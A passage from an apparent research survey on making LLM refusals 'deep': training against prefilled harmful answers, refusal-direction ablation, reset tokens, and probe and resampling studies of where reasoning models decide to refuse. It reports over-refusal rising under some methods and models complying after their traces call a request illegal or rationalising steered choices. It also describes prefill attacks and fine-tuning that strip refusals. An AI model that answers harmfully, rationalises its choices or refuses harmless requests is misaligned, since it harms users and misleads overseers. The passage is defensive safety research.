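Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model since superseded. They wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that follows immediately, even in mid-sentence. They then fine-tuned the model with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

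The first term covers only the refusal, with the harmful tokens as context, so the model does not learn to write them. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal; otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
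|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens of harmful answers. A few hundred examples therefore removed most of the early commitment over the first 40 tokens. But the test did not go beyond the 100 tokens that the training covered.

The result also helps explain why ordinary safety training is shallow. Bach and colleagues argued that gradients weaken with distance from the start of the answer, while Lyu and colleagues argued that they weaken where the next word is predictable. In a recovery example, the refusal is hard to predict but can come 100 tokens into the answer. The model still learned to refuse there, which favours Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

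Qi and colleagues note that such text is incoherent, but the incoherence may be useful. If grammar normally delays a refusal until the end of a sentence, these examples teach the model to refuse mid-sentence anyway.

### A switch at every position

A recovery example contains one switch from compliance to refusal. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained models to make that switch at every token of a harmful response. They had tested the chat version of Llama-3-8B on 800 adversarial prompts and found that it refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice later. They argue that a refusal at the start must rely on the request alone, which may not contain enough information.

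In the notation above, their loss for one harmful request is

$$-\log P(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term trains the model on a recovery example, in which a refusal follows a harmful start that can be as long as the whole answer. The second trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next word at every position of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives 200 examples of switching to refusal instead of one.

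The models, also superseded now, came from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. After training with ordinary refusals, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had an average attack success rate of 70.6% across six types of adversarial prompt. Training with the new loss reduced this to 8.8%. In a test with requests outside the chat format, the attack success rate was 25.0% after training with recovery examples and 4.0% after training with the new loss.

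These results do not show how far into an answer the model can still switch to refusing, because the prompts have it write the answer from the first word. The sum in the loss includes $t = 1$, where "sorry" is an ordinary refusal, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing more often at the start.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Both methods put the harmful text at the start of the answer, but Lyu and colleagues also tested it partway through a refusal. They cut the refusal off at a random point, inserted the first tokens of a harmful answer, and let the model write 50 more tokens. They counted it as a failure if those 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase. Llama-2-7B-chat, further trained on ordinary refusals, failed in 77% of cases when 25 tokens were inserted. Whether the model refuses seems to depend more on its most recent words than on how its answer began.

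To counter this, Lyu and colleagues trained on the worst of 32 random insertion points in each refusal. They inserted 50 harmful tokens at each point and scored the resulting text $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text, and $R$ is the same average for the likeliest of four stock refusal openings. If $H$ is −0.6 and $R$ is −2.1, the score is 1.5, and the model strongly favours continuing. The training then teaches the model to write the refusal from the point with the highest score.

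The table gives failure rates for Llama-2-7B-chat after three kinds of training. The recovery examples here always had 50 harmful tokens.

| Training | 25 tokens at the start | 100 tokens at the start | 25 tokens inside a refusal | 100 tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Worst insertion points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

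Training on recovery examples generalised fairly well to harmful text in positions not seen in training, but it worked better on harmful text at the start of the answer. It also worked less well when the harmful text was longer than in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rate after recovery training rose from 4.2% with 50 harmful tokens at the start to 20.6% with 75, which suggests that the model had partly learned how far into an answer to switch to refusing. In Llama-2-7B-chat, however, the rise was gradual.

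Both methods did far better than training on ordinary refusals in every test, but training on insertions consistently beat training on recovery examples only when the harmful text interrupted a refusal. When the harmful text came at the start, training on insertions did about as well as recovery examples in Llama-2-7B-chat, better in Llama-3.1-8B at 75 and 100 tokens, and worse in Gemma-2-9B. The consistent gain may arise because the model can resume an interrupted refusal that is still in its context, so staying consistent with earlier text favours refusing. The model may also have learned to refuse after any abrupt change of direction. Inserting harmless text into a helpful answer would test this.

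### Does the training remove early commitment or postpone it?

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested recovery training at a much greater depth. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused in 47.0% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0% to 1.3% without that training. They say the method places refusals within about the first hundred tokens and conclude that it "merely pushes the failure point deeper".

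The model still refuses some of the time at token 500, five times the depth of its training examples, but less reliably than at token 100, where it refused about 90% of the time. Its refusals should have almost disappeared by token 500 if it had learned only to switch somewhere in the first hundred tokens, and the rate should have stayed near 90% if it had learned to switch whenever its answer was harmful.

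This test also covered only 50 new tokens, so these rates may miss later refusals. Suppose 55% of answers switch to refusing within 50 tokens. If the same share of the remainder switched in each further 50 tokens, the total would reach 80% after 100 tokens and 96% after 200. But the model might never refuse the other 45% of requests, and the total would then stay at 55%. Longer continuations would show which is closer to the truth.

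A little unrelated training can also undo late refusal. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Early commitment is a strong default, but it is not inherent in token-by-token generation, since a small amount of training weakens it even at 500 tokens.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined recovery training, which targets output depth, with training that targets the layers. Their method, DeepRefusal, first computes a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, it randomly removes this direction from the hidden states, and the model has to refuse anyway. It selects each layer with probability $p$, then each token within a selected layer with probability $p$. At their preferred setting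 of $p = 0.5$, it therefore removes the direction at about a quarter of layer-token combinations. The recovery examples had 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

Xie and colleagues tested each part separately on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after a prefill and how often it did so when they removed the refusal direction during the test.

| Training | After a prefill | With the direction removed |
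|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part fixed one weakness and left the other almost unchanged. A model can learn to refuse without its main refusal direction yet still continue an answer that starts harmfully, and it can learn to switch to refusing partway through an answer while still depending on that direction. Making refusal more redundant inside the network therefore doesn't make it available later in the answer.

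However, a variant that recomputed the direction during training gave harmful answers after 76.2% of prefills, although it apparently still used recovery examples. The unstable direction may have interfered with the rest of the training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also trains models to refuse while refusal directions are missing, so that they learn a second, redundant mechanism. Its training refusals come from the model itself, because refusals in another model's style hindered the new mechanism.

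### Discarding the answer and starting again

With recovery examples, the harmful start stays in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the vocabulary so that models could delete that start. When the model writes this token, software shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context.

The training used base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both now superseded, and had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to follow the unsafe start of an answer with the reset token and a safe answer. DPO then trained them to prefer an answer that starts unsafely, resets and ends safely over one that is unsafe throughout, and to prefer a safe answer with no reset over one that resets and then becomes unsafe.

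Only the second stage had much effect. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama used the reset token in 0.2% of its answers after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second. After both stages, 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a version that went through both stages without the reset token.

Most of these resets probably didn't prevent a harmful answer, since the version without the token was unsafe on only about 5% of the prompts. Zhang, Chi and colleagues regard many of them as false alarms. DPO may also have taught the model to start unsafely and then reset, because the preferred answers do that. A reset can also come early in the answer, as in one of their examples, where the model resets after writing only "Sure".

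Like a new assistant header, the reset token lets the model begin a fresh answer. The operator can also adjust how readily the model resets by changing the token's logit. On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced throughput by 12%. Lowering the logit by 5 removed most of this delay at a similar level of safety, while lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

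Later designs delete less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that discarding several pages because of one toxic phrase is wasteful. Its method lets the model return to any point and replace only the unsafe part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token that identifies the type of violation and another that specifies how far to go back.

### Deciding before the reply begins

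Another approach leaves the decision in the first few tokens and tries to control it there. In 2024, Qi and colleagues tested a simple version, a fine-tuning loss that strongly penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Standard fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, while fine-tuning with the constrained loss raised it only to 4.6%.

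In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* applied this idea to conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several turns. Before each reply, the model writes a line about the user's intent and the possible harm, then a line with its decision, "comply" or "refuse". These two lines are a short version, in a fixed format, of the reasoning that some models write at length.

The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on conversations they already know to be harmful or harmless. The model gets a reward if its decision in the last turn is correct and a reply follows, so the training needs no judge. A second version uses a judge and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

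Across five multi-turn benchmarks, the version without a judge raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Prompting for the two lines without training reached only 66.3% and 71.8%. The explicit decision seems essential, because when the researchers trained Llama with the assessment but no decision line, it did worse than the original model on attacks written by people.

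*ShallowDefend* also compares the model's predictions before and after this training, using the same prompt. The divergence is spread over the positions where the assessment would be, peaks near where the decision would be, and then fades. With ordinary safety training, it is highest at the opening. However, the paper measures divergence on the original model's ordinary answers, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision. This shows that training changed predictions beyond the opening, but measuring divergence on assessments that the models actually wrote would better show where the changes occur.

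The researchers tested this more directly by forcing the decision in 104 held-out conversations. When the decision was "refuse", even untrained models always replied safely. When it was "comply", the untrained models' replies became far less safe, but the trained models' replies remained much safer than theirs. The trained models often went against a written decision to comply, although *ShallowDefend* describes the decision as binding. The training must therefore have changed the reply as well as the decision.

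The reply itself is still vulnerable. When the researchers forced the decision "refuse" and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection in untrained models. Protection declined gradually in the trained Llama, but the trained Qwen3 did little better than its untrained version, and protection eventually fell in every model. *ShallowDefend* gives the model time to assess a request before it commits, but does much less to help it switch to refusing once a harmful reply has begun.

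### What the methods cost

The table shows how the methods affected over-refusal and general ability. MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval compares answers with those of a reference model. The first figure comes from the original model, except for the reset token and random removal, where it comes from a model with comparable training but without the new method. A dash means the main results include no figure.

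| Method | Model | Harmless prompts refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-chat | – | AlpacaEval 51.8% → 49.5% |
| Recovery examples (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | Gemma-2-9B | XSTest 14.0% → 12.8% | – |
| Switch at every position | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | – | GSM8K 91.6% → 89.0%, AlpacaEval 97.8% → 94.3% |
| Reset token | Llama-3-8B | – | MT-Bench 6.68 → 7.12 |
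| Reset token | Gemma-2-2B | – | MT-Bench 5.20 → 4.96 |
| Random removal with recovery examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.5% → 29.0% | GSM8K 70.5% → 72.4%, MT-Bench 6.27 → 5.94 |
| *ShallowDefend*, without a judge | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest 10.0% → 20.4% | MT-Bench 6.20 → 5.86 |
| *ShallowDefend*, without a judge | Qwen3-8B | XSTest 7.2% → 26.4% | MT-Bench 6.08 → 7.36 |

*ShallowDefend* has the clearest drawback, since it at least doubled over-refusal in both models. The models' scores on six standard ability tests hardly changed, but the researchers ran those tests without the chat template, so the models never wrote the assessment or decision lines. The tests therefore can't show whether those lines make answers worse.

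Recovery examples alone have no consistent effect on over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary refusal training, these examples lowered over-refusal from 39.5% to 20.0% in Llama-3-8B but raised it from 20.0% to 28.5% in Gemma-7B. Zhang and colleagues report an increase for Llama-2, but their figures show a slight decrease for Gemma-2-9B.

A more predictable drawback of random removal is over-refusal. As $p$ rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 28.5% to 49.5%. These figures may be too low, because the training data included 500 other prompts from the two benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used to measure over-refusal. The full method also lowered the MT-Bench score from the original chat model's 6.89 to 5.94.

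Lyu and colleagues do not report how their insertion training affects over-refusal or general ability. This is a serious gap because any refusal phrase counts as a success in their main tests, so a model that added "I cannot" to every answer, harmful or not, would get a perfect score.

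## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model first outputs a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. A few fixed template tokens then close the trace, and the answer that the user sees follows.

"The first output token" is therefore ambiguous for these models. They predict the first token of the trace, usually something like "Okay", from the last prompt token. The first token of the answer, where an ordinary chat model would write "I'm sorry", comes much later, and they predict it from the last closing token. The model could decide whether to refuse before the trace begins, during it, or at the closing tokens.

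Researchers disagree about whether a model chooses to comply or refuse during its reasoning trace, or whether the trace only elaborates a choice already determined by the prompt. Both sides draw on experiments with small open-weight models, often the same ones.

### What a probe can read before the trace

The main evidence that reasoning models choose early whether to comply or refuse comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). The paper tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it one. The paper then tested whether a linear probe could predict that label from the final-layer hidden state of the reasoning trace's first token.

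The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the hidden state rather than the text. Probes applied at earlier positions in the prompt did poorly, but accuracy jumped at the last few prompt tokens.

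These scores leave more room for the trace than they seem to. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, depending on which trace it happens to write. A probe that only knew which half a prompt belonged to would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 - 0.1}{2} = 0.90$$

even though every single outcome remained open until the model wrote its trace. An AUROC in this range shows that the prompt largely sets the odds. It doesn't show that the trace is idle.

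Results outside refusal are mixed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models would call an external tool. Before the trace began, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. Steering along the direction of the probed choice reversed up to 79% of decisions in one setting, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it produced a trace that justified setting the volume to 100. A trace can therefore be a rationalisation of a choice that came from elsewhere. However, the steering was applied throughout the trace as well as on the prompt, so this result does not isolate the effect of the model's state before the trace.

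*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that chooses whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe could predict the model's choice at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. With reasoning on, a probe did hardly better than predictions from the text alone for most of the trace, then its AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end. The model seems to decide early only when it has to answer without reasoning first.

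### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tracked the prediction along the trace with a probe that read the last layer at the end of each sentence. They used three s1.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained to imitate its traces. None of the five had safety training for its reasoning. The judges that come with three benchmarks of harmful requests provided the labels, "safe" or "unsafe".

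The probes were scored by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the safe answers and is usually right when it predicts one. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the trace to between 75 and 80 at its end. Randomly guessing "safe" as often as safe answers occur scored 27 on short traces, so the probe achieved nearly half of its eventual gain over guessing before the model had written anything. Given 30 to 40 sentences of the trace, a probe could still score 50 to 60 when predicting an answer 50 sentences away.

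The hidden states were also more informative than the text. On complete short traces from s1.1-7B, the probe scored 69, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from reading the text. Human readers also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Chan and colleagues' only intervention was to cut traces short to obtain labels, and they acknowledge that the relationship may be only a correlation.

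A probe's reading at any single token of a reasoning trace is unreliable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven reasoning models, the predicted probability of a harmful answer changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Single-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for probes that kept the strongest signal in each dimension over all the tokens so far.

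One reason for the instability may be that a hidden state has to help predict the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the name of a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that name 97% of the time, but could identify the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions and the probe used the whole trace so far: the final answer was then easier to read than the candidate. Still, a refusal probe that fires in the middle of a trace may be detecting that the model is about to write "illegal", not that it has decided to refuse.

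### The drop before the visible answer

That possibility matters for the best-known result on this subject, from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025). Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on last-layer hidden states to separate refusals of AdvBench requests from answers to ordinary chat. The classifier was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and trace in a range of reasoning models, and called its output the refusal score.

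In models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose to about the same level as in safer models from the same families and stayed there through much of the trace. It then fell sharply at the closing tokens, with a larger drop in deeper layers. In safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse throughout the trace and that something suppresses this intention at the last moment.

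But the chance of a refusal can't fall at tokens that are the same every time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of complying, given the prompt and the finished trace. If the same closing tokens always follow, the chance is still 80% after them, because they add no information. Only the probe's reading drops at the closing tokens. A model that is about to comply should have a low refusal score there, so the plateau needs explaining rather than the drop.

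On the plateau, the probe is probably detecting harm, which its training examples did not separate from refusal. Ri and colleagues found that hidden states from traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance are far apart at the start, closer together in the middle, and far apart again at the end. A harm signal present in both kinds of trace would fit this pattern. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found something similar in a medical model, though not along a reasoning trace. While the model processed the request, signs of concern about safety appeared in 11 of the 14 requests it refused and also in the six harmful requests it answered. No sign of refusal formed at any point in those six.

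Yin and colleagues also passed each attention head's output at the closing tokens through the probe to find the heads that lowered the refusal score most. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. This is evidence that late attention affects the outcome, whatever the probe measures. But a model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also give few harmful answers. The researchers then fine-tuned two R1-distilled models on the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest drops in refusal score. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other, nearly as far as with the full set.

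### A drop at the start of the trace

*First Token Matters* places the failure at the start of the trace. It compares R1-distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. As the models processed harmful prompts, their projections on these directions were fairly similar. At the first output token, the projection stayed high in the chat models but fell sharply in the reasoning models.

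The argument about fixed tokens also applies here, because these reasoning models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", whether they go on to comply or refuse. At that point the chat model is starting a refusal and the reasoning model is starting a reasoning trace, so a direction that partly encodes the wording of refusals would separate the two models for that reason alone.

The interventions are more informative because they put something at the start of the trace that the model would not have written. Starting the trace with a single safety-related word lowered the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. A learned vector in the same place brought both rates below 5%, but it didn't help at all when placed before the prompt. The opening of a trace therefore strongly influences the outcome. The influence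 is imprecise, though, since the learned vector also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 13% to 37% in the smaller model and from 5% to 12% in the larger one.

### Writing the trace again

The most direct test of whether the trace matters is to have the model write several and compare the outcomes. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores across all answers to a prompt and across answers that share a trace.

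| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences the outcome. For three of the models, the averages are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because splitting the answers into smaller groups can by itself halve the standard deviation. If exactly one of 25 answers complies fully, by pure chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the five groups.

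The researchers next examined individual prompts that the model refused after some reasoning traces and complied with after others, a difference that chance can't explain. For one prompt, all ten new answers after each of three traces were refusals, and all ten after each of the other two complied. They took 32 such prompts per model, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model write the rest ten times. The outcome was often settled after one sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it settled gradually over the trace in GPT-OSS-20B.

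In the distilled model, very similar openings could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, two first sentences that restated it in nearly the same words led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. These models commit at the start of the trace without weighing reasons, much as ordinary chat models commit at the start of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to reason about safety policies, comes closer to deliberating, although it also differs from the distilled model in size.

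Ri and colleagues cut reasoning traces at fixed fractions of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Their measure is the average of $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, so an even split scores 1. With only the first 20% of the trace, every model scored below 0.2, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to about 95 answers in 100 agreeing. They take this to mean that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome, but the measure reflects only how much answers from the same cut agree with each other. It would be zero at both cuts if all eight answers refused at 20% and all eight complied at 100%.

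A second test avoids this problem. Three large models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from before and after each switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of these came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the same direction as the text.

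The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions because the groups averaged over different prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses. Across all their prompts, GPT-OSS-20B hardly varied in whether it refused a given prompt. Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning on and off, and 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. For most requests, then, the prompt almost entirely determines whether these models refuse, while for a minority the outcome depends on the trace.

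### Text and hidden states together

A reasoning trace affects the answer through its words, and the hidden states that the model computes alongside them may carry further information. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the words and the hidden states in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model's hidden states away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it had refused.

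| Steering | Trace | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the words of the trace affect the decision, because replacing them reversed about half of the refusals without any steering. The other half remained, so the prompt still had some influence. Under steering, compliance was higher when the original trace was removed, so the trace seems to have counteracted the steering. That comparison lacks a control, because removing the trace might have led the model to comply with some of the requests even without steering.

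Yin and colleagues found that cutting the trace short made poorly aligned models refuse more often, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites similar results. In the steering experiment, removing the trace led to fewer refusals. This difference may be due to the choice of prompts, because Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so their original traces mostly argued for refusing. Switching reasoning on made three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested more compliant, but made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. The results of steering Sarvam-30B suggest that influence may also build up over the text.

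### A trace that recognises the harm before a compliant answer

Chan and colleagues give an example in which s1.1 receives a harmful request from the StrongREJECT benchmark. In its reasoning trace, the model goes through opposing views and writes that the task is illegal and that it should not respond. Its answer then gives harmful instructions.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in only 3% to 12% of cases. Either one can be the more harmful. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a case in which the model works through dangerous details in its trace and then refuses, and another in which it writes a harmless-looking trace about a fictional game and then gives a harmful answer.

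Several explanations fit the printed text of the s1.1 case. To choose between them, one could cut the trace at different points, have the model finish it 100 times from each point, and count the compliant answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Trace kept | The prompt settled it | The opening settled it | The reasoning settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 55 | 55 |
| First sentence | 96 | 94 | 57 |
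| Up to "this is illegal" | 95 | 93 | 20 |
| All of it | 97 | 96 | 96 |

In the first two columns, the sentence about illegality has almost no effect, and the model would have complied without it. In the last column, recognising the harm makes a refusal likely, but something later in the trace leads the model to comply instead. This is the only case in which the model was going to refuse and then changed course. A refusal probe might show the same plateau and drop in all three cases.

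Rewriting the sentence by hand would be a worse test than resampling it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that edits the model would not have written itself have small and unstable effects compared with resampling. The model can also restate a deleted thought a few sentences later, so getting traces that never include it takes repeated resampling. Comparing those traces with the original would show how much "this is illegal" contributed to the decision.
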